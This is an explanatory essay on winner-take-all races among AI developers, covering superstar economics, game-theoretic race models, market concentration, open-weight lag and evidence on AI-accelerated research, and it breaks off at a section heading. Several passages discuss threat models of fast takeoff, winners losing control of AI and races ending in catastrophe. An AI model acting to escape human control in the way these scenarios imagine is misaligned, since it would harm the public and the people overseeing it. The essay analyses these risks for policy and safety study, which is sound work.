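# Winner-Take-All Competition in AI Development and Its Effects on Human Flourishing and Sense-Making

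## What is a winner-take-all race, and why might it matter for human lives?

Winner-take-all competition in artificial intelligence (AI) is rivalry among developers who expect the leader to get most of the reward. That reward may be profit, market share, or military and political power. Critics think this competition pushes companies to release AI systems before they are safe and before schools, workplaces and governments have had time to adjust. They also think it pushes companies to design products to win users in ways that do those users some harm.

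As of December 2026, the main competitors are four American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, followed by Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Some of the worry about the race comes from inside these companies. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if needed (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercial "race to the bottom", in which rivals lower their standards to keep up with one another, can make AI's risks more acute. Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* and added that Anthropic was then winning the race.

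### Small leads and large rewards

Frank and Cook define a winner-take-all market as one in which small differences in performance bring enormous differences in reward. Their encyclopedia entry, *Winner-Take-All Society*, contrasts this with piece-rate work, where someone who assembles 101 widgets in a week earns 1 per cent more than a colleague who assembles 100. The idea is older than the AI industry. Sherwin Rosen analysed it in a 1981 article on the economics of superstars, and Frank and Cook's earlier book, *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995), extended the analysis from sport and entertainment to law, finance, publishing and other fields.

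Recording can turn a small difference in quality into a large gap in income, as an invented example shows. Two sopranos sing to the same public, and most listeners find the first about 2 per cent better. Each can fill 100 halls of 1,000 seats in a year. The first charges $20.40 a ticket and the second $20, so they take $2.04 million and $2 million. Then both start selling recordings, and an extra copy costs almost nothing to make. A million listeners each buy one album at $10, and nine in ten choose the first soprano because they slightly prefer her. Both sing as they did before, but the first now takes $9 million and the second $1 million.

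A market tends to become winner-take-all when one performer can serve nearly everybody at little extra cost and customers cannot make up for lower quality by buying more of it. In Frank and Cook's example, two average surgeons are a poor substitute for one gifted surgeon. When one person's work affects so much, very high pay can be rational. Frank, in *Being Rich Doesn't Mean You're More Hardworking*, imagines a company with $10 billion in annual earnings choosing between two candidates for chief executive, one of whom would raise earnings by 3 per cent more than the other. The better candidate would add $300 million a year more and so would be a bargain at $100 million.

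In a winner-take-all market, rewards depend on rank more than on absolute performance. Frank's example is the tennis player Steffi Graf, who earned considerably more in the year after an attacker stabbed her rival Monica Seles, although Graf's play had hardly changed. This matters for AI because a company can improve its position by getting ahead of its rivals, even if it doesn't get better itself.

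Frank and Cook object mainly to waste. Contestants for the top places make costly investments that cancel each other out, as when every athlete takes steroids and the finishing order stays the same. Frank and Cook call remedies such as a ban on steroids "positional arms control". FEE's *Confusion over Our “Winner-Take-All” Society*, from a free-market organisation, objects that this framing overlooks how much other people gain when competition makes producers more productive. Frank concedes much of this, noting that more people got better pianos when cheap transport let a handful of the best makers displace the local ones. Whether the public loses therefore depends on what the contestants do to win and who is harmed, and can't be judged from the size of the winner's reward alone.

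A race rewards arriving before rivals, but a winner-take-all market need not, since a soprano can become the best in the world at forty without having been first at anything. The case for treating AI as both a race and a winner-take-all market rests largely on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help to build their more capable successors. In Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, argues that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, makes better versions of itself, so whoever gets there first "theoretically gets a runaway lead". "Theoretically" is an important qualification. Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, doubts that AI has a finish line. A moon landing is a clear finish, whereas AI improves continuously, and researchers have no agreed definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the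 human-level system that many people name as the goal.

### Two developers, careful or fast

Whether a race harms anyone outside it depends on its externalities, which are good or bad effects on people other than those who cause them. A small model with two developers, A and B, shows how this works. The numbers are made up, and only their ranking matters.

Two developers each choose to be careful or fast in a market worth 10. If both move at the same speed, they get 5 each. If only one is fast, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Each developer also loses 2 from every fast release, whichever of them made it, through accidents, lawsuits and lost public trust in the whole industry. The public loses 6 from each one.

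| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 5, B 5, public 0 | A −1, B 7, public −6 |
| A is fast | A 7, B −1, public −6 | A 1, B 1, public −12 |

If B is careful, A gets 7 by going fast and 5 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going fast and −1 by being careful. Going fast is better by 2 either way. The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 1 each, when they could have had 5 each by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a collective-action problem, in which each party acts reasonably for itself but all end up worse off than if they had agreed to act otherwise. The public loses 12, which neither developer's payoff includes.

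Trust does not help in a prisoner's dilemma. Even if A were certain that B would be careful, A would still gain by going fast, so the two need a binding agreement or a change in the payoffs.

Suppose that customers and courts hold a hasty release against its maker when a carefully tested alternative was on sale, so that a developer who goes fast alone loses a further 3. That developer now gets 4 instead of 7, which is less than the 5 it would get by being careful. If its rival goes fast, it still does better by going fast too. This is an assurance game, in which each developer would be careful if it were sure the other would be. It is stable for both to be careful, but it is also stable for both to go fast.

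If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, being careful brings A 5*p* − (1 − *p*) on average, and going fast brings 4*p* + (1 − *p*). Being careful is the better choice when *p* is above two thirds. This threshold depends on how much of the 10 a lone fast developer takes. If it takes 8, the threshold falls to one third. If it takes all 10, A gains nothing by being careful even when certain that B will be, and the assurance game is on the verge of becoming a prisoner's dilemma. So in this model, the belief that one winner will take everything does harm even if it is false, because each developer must be surer of the other before being careful makes sense. Formal race models work this out with many more variables.

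People who write about AI companies often say "prisoner's dilemma" when they describe something nearer to an assurance game. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, uses the first term and then explains that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down alone "without some assurance that the other would not take advantage". If that is what they really want, verification could solve much of the problem, since each company mostly lacks confidence in the other. Verification will not be enough if they are only saying what is convenient. Martin also points to pressure from investors, which a two-player model leaves out. Both companies were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and investors react badly to a slowdown whatever the rival does.

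When many players face this problem, it is called a "multipolar trap". *Meditations on Moloch*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014), popularised the term for any competition in which people can gain an edge by sacrificing something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice get ahead, the rest copy them or drop out, and everyone ends up in roughly the same position as before, but without the thing they sacrificed. Alexander's examples include sweatshops and arms races. Adding competitors makes such traps worse. If A has nine rivals, each 95 per cent likely to be careful and each deciding independently, the chance that all nine are careful is only about 63 per cent. If one fast rival is enough to spoil the outcome, that is less than the two-thirds in the example above.

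Alexander writes that spare resources, physical limits and coordination can prevent these traps, but he expects technology to weaken all three. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that he is too pessimistic because he seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that assuming 95 per cent selfishness would change the picture. The payoff table allows a rough check. Going fast gains a developer 2 and harms the public by 6. A developer that gave the public's loss 5 per cent of the weight of its own would count that harm as a loss of 0.3 and still go fast. It would hold back only if the harm to the public were above 40. In this model, a little concern for the public does a lot to prevent catastrophes but very little to prevent ordinary harms.

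### Flourishing and sense-making

The table lists the public's losses only as numbers, but critics of the AI race have particular losses in mind. Many speak of human flourishing, meaning a life that goes well as a whole. In 2017, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed measuring it in five domains: happiness and life satisfaction, mental and physical health, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, and close social relationships. He added financial and material stability as a condition for sustaining the other five. Measuring several domains is useful because a product can improve one while harming another. A chatbot might make a lonely person more satisfied this evening but leave them with fewer friends next year, and a satisfaction survey would record only the gain.

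Writers on AI policy use "flourishing" more loosely. *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, a Harvard paper, makes it the purpose of governing technology and treats political stability and economic empowerment as preconditions for flourishing. Before the current debate about AI, Frank and Cook (1995) argued in *Winner-Take-All Markets*, the opening chapter of their book, that such markets waste talent and change the culture in ways that affect individual wellbeing.

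Sense-making is how people, alone and together, work out what is happening and what to do about it. The term comes from the study of organisations, especially the work of the psychologist Karl Weick. His best-known case is the Mann Gulch fire of 1949, which killed 13 firefighters in Montana. The crew expected a fire they could put out by the next morning. When it advanced towards them, their foreman lit a second fire and told them to lie down in its ashes. He survived by doing this himself, but the order made no sense to the others, and they ran. In Weick's reading, the situation changed faster than the crew could revise their shared understanding of it, and when they lost that understanding, they could no longer act as a group.

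Daniel Schmachtenberger and the Consilience Project, a publication he helped to found, later applied the term "sense-making" to whole societies as well as crews and companies. They ask whether a public can still establish what is true well enough to govern itself. The Center for Humane Technology's *The Issues* uses "shared understanding" to mean much the same thing, describing it as society's ability to agree on a basic sense of reality. Sense-making across a whole society is harder to measure than anything Weick studied, so claims that it is declining deserve more suspicion.

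### From social media to AI

Tristan Harris did more than anyone to apply these ideas to competition in AI. A former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, he first argued that social media companies paid by advertisers would build whatever kept people looking. In *Tristan Harris on How AI Worsens Ills Caused by Social Media*, Harris (2024) argued that incentives predict outcomes in AI too, and singled out "the pressure to be first to market" for generative AI. In his TED talk *The Narrow Path*, Harris (2025) described companies racing to AGI under pressures that reward shortcuts, each telling itself that "if I don't build it, someone else will". The social media precedent is less settled than he makes it sound, since researchers still dispute how much social media contributed to the rise in anxiety among young people.

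Harris and Raskin gave the fullest account of how the race works in Center for Humane Technology's *Ask Us Anything 2025* (2025). A company launches an impressive model and attracts millions of users. Investors see the user numbers and put in more capital, which pays for researchers and chips, while the users' conversations become training data. The company uses all of these to build its next model, and the cycle repeats. Raskin argues that profit alone does not explain this behaviour, because a company interested only in profit would fear the lawsuits. On their account, someone who expects to live forever under a rival's power if the rival wins the race will dismiss lawsuits, lost jobs and even deaths as "acceptable collateral damage".

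That account runs together what AI does, what competition adds to it, and what the belief in a single winner adds to ordinary competition. A monopolist could also sell a flattering chatbot if flattery paid, and fake videos would fool people even if only one company made the tools. Taken apart, the argument is a chain:

1. Developers, or the people who fund them, expect the leader to collect far more than the runner-up. They may be wrong about this and still act on it.
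2. That expectation leads them to release systems sooner than they otherwise would. The alternative explanation is that new ideas and cheaper computing set the pace, and a lone company would exploit those too.
3. Haste leaves less safety effort (the time, staff and computing power that go into making a system safe) and gives everyone else less time to adapt. Amodei hopes for the reverse, a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety.
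4. Rivalry for users shapes the products. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Roadmap* holds that companies build chatbots to mimic intimacy because dependent users chat more and so supply more data. Against this, users with a choice can leave a product that serves them badly.
5. Lives go worse, and people find it harder to understand their situation together, than they would have with less competition.

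After the first step, the argument splits into two parts, one about speed and the other about product design, and either could fail without the other. A company might test every model thoroughly and still design it to be hard to stop using, and a slower industry could go on competing for children's attention as before.

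## Does the AI market really favour a single winner?

People who expect a single winner in AI may mean that one company will take most of the revenue, that a lead of a few months will become a commercial advantage lasting years, or that whoever first builds very capable AI will gain lasting power over everyone else, including governments. One of these claims can be true without the others. A company could take most of the revenue this year and lose it next year, and a developer that kept its best model off the market could gain great power while selling very little.

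By December 2026, the market looked like a contest among a few developers who kept overtaking one another. Revenue may still concentrate in one of them, but commercial leads have been short-lived. The claim that a winner would gain lasting power is the hardest to test, because it depends mostly on recursive self-improvement, which has only recently become measurable.

### Forces that favour a few large developers

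Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, set out the economic case for concentration. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Training one costs a great deal, and serving each further customer costs little, so the average cost per customer falls as the number of customers rises. Suppose that training costs $1 billion a year and that serving one user for a year costs $5. (These figures are only for illustration.)

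| Users | Training cost per user | Serving cost per user | Average cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $100 | $5 | $105 |
| 100 million | $10 | $5 | $15 |
| 1 billion | $1 | $5 | $6 |

If both charge $15 a year, the largest developer makes $9 per user, while a rival with 10 million users loses $90 per user. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can serve it more cheaply than two or more firms can. Vipra and Korinek think the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly.

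The tendency towards a single winner is stronger when training costs are larger relative to the market. If training costs $1 billion, two developers with 500 million users each have an average cost of $7 per user, a dollar more than a monopolist serving all of them. If training costs $20 billion, the two developers' average cost is $45 and the monopolist's is $25. Suppose a billion users will each pay $60 a year and are divided equally among the developers. That market could support 55 developers when training costs $1 billion, but only two when it costs $20 billion. Low serving costs therefore don't produce a monopoly by themselves, but they do when training costs grow faster than what customers will pay.

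Serving AI also costs more than copying a song. Every answer uses chips and electricity, and an AI agent that works on a task for hours uses far more of both than a chatbot answering one question. The advantage of size shrinks as the cost of serving rises relative to the cost of training.

Other forces favour developers who are already large. Chips and skilled researchers are scarce, and a company with more revenue can outbid others for both. Its users also produce data. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, raises the possibility that closed developers, who don't release their models' parameters, will gain an edge by training directly on user feedback. A developer with few users would have less feedback.

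Switching costs help keep customers from leaving. A company may have tested its software with one model and trained its staff to use it, and a person may not want to lose an assistant that remembers two years of conversations. Distribution also matters. Vipra and Korinek note that Google and Microsoft built models into products that people already used. People may choose a slightly worse assistant inside a familiar word processor over a better one that requires a new account.

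All of this is consistent with more than one winner. Vipra and Korinek expected "a single, or a small number of" leading producers, with intense competition among models behind the frontier, the highest level of capability anyone has reached. They were arguing against a memo leaked from Google in May 2023, in which a senior engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had any significant barrier to keep rivals out.

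### A market with several leaders

Three years later, both sides of that argument look partly right. Few companies have reached the frontier, as Vipra and Korinek expected, but the barriers have not protected whoever was in front. In mid-2023 OpenAI was the clear market leader, with GPT-4. On 3 December 2026 the top score among publicly available models belonged to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

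The leading AI model has close competitors from three other developers. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) listed scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis on the day in October when the Chinese company Moonshot launched that model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points and Kimi had 55. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 53 each.

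Revenue gives a less even picture. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At such rates, a company with a tenth of the leader's revenue that grows tenfold a year, while the leader grows 3.5-fold, catches up in a little over two years. Todd thinks it is only a matter of time before Anthropic earns most of the revenue of the companies in his chart, which leaves out Google's Gemini. This supports the claim that one company may take most of the revenue, at least for a while, but counts against the claim that an early lead lasts, because that company would not be the one that led in 2023.

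Even a company with a very large market share may face strong competition. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chain, draws on the economist Carl Shapiro's point that concentration can rise because efficient firms are winning customers. A better sign of weak competition is that a company can raise its prices or let its product get worse without losing customers.

Many customers can easily switch AI providers. Willison tried Kimi by giving a command-line tool the web address of Moonshot's service, an access key and the name of the model. The same tool works with any provider that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. A business set up like this can send difficult work to an expensive model and routine work to a cheap one, and can choose different models the next month. Switching is harder for someone whose assistant holds years of personal history, which may protect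 consumer products from competition more than products sold to programmers.

Prices show the pressure too. Moonshot charges $2 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) a customer sends to Kimi K3.1 Pro and $10 for every million the model produces. That is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Todd also thinks that competition from open models pushes prices below what AI is worth to its users. That is good for users, but it means developers earn less than the size of the market would suggest.

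### How long a lead lasts

Open-weight models offer a way to measure, in days, how long a commercial lead lasts. Anyone can download and run such a model, so once one reaches a given capability level, the first developer to reach that level can no longer charge a monopoly price for it.

For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open-weight model could be downloaded. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December.

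Measuring the lag on the day an open model is released makes open models look closer to the frontier than they usually are, because the gap grows by a day every day until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have averaged four months behind since January 2026.

The real gap may be longer than either figure. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, or standard tests of capability. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. One likely reason is that developers tune their models to public tests, or that the questions end up in training data. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models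 they had not released.

Even ten months is a short commercial advantage compared with the twenty years of a drug patent. But a company can stay ahead for a long time by repeatedly gaining short leads. Interconnects describes the market in similar terms, with open models in "a state of perpetual catch-up". Once an open model can do a task, the cost of that task falls steeply, but the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and many customers keep paying for them. On this account, no single invention protects the leader, so it has to keep improving its models to stay ahead.

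### Could AI research make leads grow?

Recursive self-improvement might make a single winner more likely. A developer can use a new model for its own research before selling it, and during that time rivals fall further behind because they can't buy or study the model.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current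 acceleration to help from AI.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thought the difference between 2 and 1.4 could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. The difference therefore does not necessarily mean that Anthropic is pulling ahead of other developers.

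Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. The removal makes the finding harder to check and suggests that Anthropic thinks its rivals could use a description of its methods. If so, part of its lead consists of knowledge, which tends to spread as researchers change jobs.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' work. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If computing power grows as before, better methods have to supply all the extra speed, so they must arrive perhaps two and a half to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, which means that labour must rise by the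 square of the speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty, she assumes that methods must improve two to three times as fast, which requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Each discovery also makes the next one harder, so she guesses that the multiple is now about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

If better models multiply research labour again, progress could get even faster. That would widen the leader's advantage in capability, but would not in itself lengthen its head start. Suppose two developers follow the same path three months apart, each using its own models for research. The follower reaches every point three months after the leader, however fast progress becomes. But at twice the old pace, the leader is ahead by what used to be six months of improvement, and at ten times the old pace, by what used to be two and a half years.

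The head start lengthens only if the leader has something the follower cannot get by waiting, such as more chips or a method that stays secret. The follower can shorten it by copying methods, hiring staff or learning from the leader's released products. Recursive self-improvement therefore makes a lead of fixed length more valuable, but makes it permanent only if something also stops others from catching up. Fast enough improvement might make the lead permanent if the leader could use a few months of superiority to stop its rivals altogether.

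Google's experience seems at first to contradict METR's. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on the model of that name, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It also found that AI has automated some parts of the work while humans remain involved. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a significant factor in the laboratory's stronger competitive position, according to Faridi's *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

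The two statements can both be true. AI might help a lot with some parts of the research without speeding up the whole, because the remaining parts limit the overall pace. The setting also matters, because a safety report that found a large acceleration would invite demands for more safeguards, while a chief executive talking to a financial newspaper has reason to sound as if the company is speeding up. Neither statement is as good as an outside measurement like METR's, and Google has published nothing comparable.

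In October, Google's best model scored within five points of Anthropic's, although Google reported no overall acceleration and Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. So far, then, self-improvement has not put one developer out of the others' reach. The weakness of this argument is that it rests on released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when one counts the models it uses internally. A lead could widen inside a company for months before it showed up in public scores.

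### Most technologies are not races

Scott Alexander, who popularised the term "multipolar trap", doubts that coming first in AI brings a lasting advantage. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written before the release of GPT-5, he says that Thomas Edison perhaps won the electricity race and became rich, but his descendants do not rule the world and every developed country has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford founded important car companies, but Toyota and Tesla became just as important. The pioneers of computing were British and American, but the main centre of chip manufacturing is now in Taiwan.

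Nuclear weapons are the exception that people remember, and Alexander thinks they are exceptional because a country either has them or does not. There is no slightly worse version that destroys half a city. By contrast, when the United States built stealth aircraft, its enemies had planes that were somewhat less stealthy. Alexander thinks AI is more like stealth aircraft, because a country two years behind still has a model, though a worse one.

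Alexander allowed one exception, a fast takeoff, in which an AI system passes some threshold and improves itself so quickly that a lead of months becomes a lead of centuries. He doubted this would happen, because computing power was often the limit on progress. METR's finding weakens that reason a little, since the team saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But a doubling of pace is still far short of an overnight takeoff.

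Alexander mainly criticizes people who dismiss worries about AI escaping human control because AI is an ordinary technology, yet reject any delay because the race is too important to lose. Losing by a year or two matters little if AI is ordinary. If it could take off overnight, nobody would have time to test and correct it between one level of capability and the next, and even the winner would probably lose control of it.

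The argument is strong against those two extremes but weaker against the cases between them. A country or company could do lasting harm to a rival without being centuries ahead. Two and a half years' worth of progress, as in the example above, might be enough to break into a rival's computer systems or win a war, and Alexander accepts that AI might tip the balance of a badly timed war. His historical cases also concern technologies, such as cars, that could not help to invent their successors.

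He is least convincing when he argues that it would hardly matter who won. He writes that a takeoff would create so much wealth that any leader who was not actively sadistic could let everyone enjoy it. This assumes that people who had just won power over everybody else would lose interest in using it. The losers would also have no way to correct a winner who turned out badly, which is most of what people fear about a single winner.

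### Betting on first place

Investors and governments are acting before this question is settled. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over five years, according to *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in September. A 10 per cent annual return on that sum would be $700 billion. Mills argues that frontier developers must outpace their competitors to profit from such spending, and must also keep customers from moving to cheaper open-weight models.

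OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing share sales, which added to the pressure because both had to keep producing better models to justify multi-trillion-dollar valuations. Cotra reports that in early November Anthropic said in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI.

Valuations in the trillions do not show whether investors expect a single winner. A company that is certain to get half of a $4 trillion market is worth $2 trillion, and so is a company with an even chance of getting all of it. Some of the spending also does not depend on who wins, because the owner of a data centre can rent it to whichever developer comes out ahead. A developer's own shareholders lack this protection. For them, a slower release risks lower revenue now, whatever they believe about the distant future.

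The model with two developers showed that belief in a large prize can produce a race even if the real prize is smaller. The belief can be quite weak. For example, a developer might be able to spend an extra $10 billion to raise its chance of arriving first from 30 to 40 per cent. If it thinks arriving first has a one in twenty chance of bringing $10 trillion and will otherwise bring nothing extra, the spending is worth $50 billion on average, five times its cost. The developer therefore hurries even though it is 95 per cent sure that the prize does not exist. If it also fears what a rival would do with the prize, it has a further reason to hurry, which no revenue forecast will remove.

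Mills quotes President Trump's version of the belief in a single winner: "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Market evidence does little to weaken this belief. The changes of leader since 2023 suggest that commercial leads are short, but someone who expects recursive self-improvement to make the next lead permanent can accept that history and still race.

Developers would have reason to hurry even if nobody believed in a permanent winner. When a lead lasts only a few months, a company has to earn what it can before the others catch up, then do the same with the next model. Belief in a single winner also makes companies willing to spend far more than they could earn back in those few months. That spending can make the market more concentrated. If each developer spends $20 billion on training because the others do, a market that could have supported dozens of developers has room for only two, even if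 neither has a lasting lead.

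## Why might developers move faster than they themselves want?

*OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI wanted someone to slow the race. Martin thought the companies' competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. A developer can sincerely prefer a slower race and still do best by hurrying as long as its rivals hurry, although a company that asks for a slowdown while moving as fast as it can may also be hypocritical.

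The payoff table for two developers had this result built in, whereas formal models derive it from assumptions about how speed, safety and danger are connected. This makes it easier to see what the result depends on. In these models, rivals go faster than they would if they decided together, but their results differ on whether adding competitors makes things worse and whether openness helps.

### Giving up safety for a better chance of winning

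*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford technical report that became a journal article in 2016, presents the earliest of these models. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's safety level affects the risk.

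Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams, with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, don't know how capable either of them is, and both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about 1 percentage point. A win is worth 0.8, so the team gains 0.008. The cut also adds a percentage point of risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The team is better off making the cut, and the same is true of the other team. Both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With *n* teams,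 they stop at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that is more than 1.

Both teams end up worse off by their own standards. With complete safety, each would win half the time and have an average payoff of 0.5. In the race, each still wins half the time, but half of those wins end in disaster, so the average payoff is 0.25. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same set-up to companies, and its payoff formula gives the same figures.

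Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. Suppose μ is 2, so capability matters more and a team gains less by skimping on precautions. If nobody knows anyone's capability, both teams choose complete safety and the risk is zero.

If each team learns its own capability but not its rival's, its best safety level is half its capability, so a team at 1.6 chooses 0.8 and a team at 0.4 chooses 0.2. The weaker team takes more risk because it will seldom win, so it has less to lose from a win that goes wrong. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency among human players. The stronger team still wins, but sometimes both teams are weak, and the average risk rises to 33 per cent.

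If both teams can see both capabilities, the leader has to worry about being overtaken. Say it is ahead by 0.6 and chooses a safety level of 0.9. Its rival can win by setting its own safety level just below 0.3, and a 30 per cent chance of success is better than certain defeat. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.6, the size of its lead, where the rival could overtake only by taking no precautions at all. A smaller lead means a lower safety level, and two equal teams take no precautions. The average risk is 42 per cent.

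The formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and it changes which kind of information does the most harm. In the bottom row, full information is safer than private information because a follower who partly welcomes the leader's success has less reason to take risks to overtake them.

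The AI market of late 2026 resembles the case in which developers can see each other's capabilities and the leads are small, although developers can't be sure how large the leads are because some models are unreleased.

In this model, a team can make its AI completely safe, knows what it must give up to do so, and chooses its safety level only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that real firms can respond to their rivals' actions, which allows forms of cooperation that are impossible when each firm chooses only once.

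### Why race for something with negative value?

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) treat speed and safety as competing uses of limited resources. A firm that spends more on speed is more likely to reach AGI first but has less left for making it safe. When the same industry resources are divided among more firms, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in what the paper calls "doom".

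To see why, suppose that a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total spending on speed. With one equal rival, a firm already accounts for half of that total. If it spends 1 per cent more on speed, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5 per cent. With nine equal rivals, the same increase raises its chance by about 0.9 per cent, because much less of the competition is with itself. Suppose also that the risk of disaster equals the fraction of the winner's budget that went to speed, and that losing is as bad as a disaster. Two firms would then each put a third of their budgets into speed, three firms 40 per cent and ten firms 47 per cent. (This is a much simpler set-up than the one in the working paper.)

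Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the number of firms passes a critical level, the risk becomes so high that reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firms themselves, yet they still race. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

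In a hypothetical race, AGI is worth 30 to the firm that wins, and building it carries a 30 per cent chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm 100. Winning is then worth 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 100 = −9, so a firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, staying out leaves the firm with −0.3 × 100 = −30. Joining with an even chance of winning gives 0.5 × 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 100 = −19.5, so the firm joins.

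The argument depends on the danger staying the same when one firm stays out. If the remaining firm could then be careful, and the chance of catastrophe fell to 15 per cent, staying out would be worth −15 and the other firm should stay out. A developer who says "if I don't build it, someone else will" is claiming both that someone else will build it and that they will do so just as dangerously, and the second claim needs its own evidence.

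In this model, restricting firms' computing power or money always delays AGI, but below the critical market size it also makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. When there are few competitors and the goal is still worth reaching, a firm with more resources can invest in safety as well as speed, and a cap can reduce the safety work. Above the critical size, the effect reverses, and giving firms more resources makes doom more likely. A regulator would therefore need to know whether the industry is above or below that size, which depends on how dangerous AGI is, the question people disagree about most. Even a cap that makes AGI more dangerous might be worth having if governments used the delay well.

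The model also allows a less cynical reading of OpenAI's request, in which the company is both self-interested and sincere. Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may support regulation because rules that bind everybody reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

### Are two rivals safer than ten?

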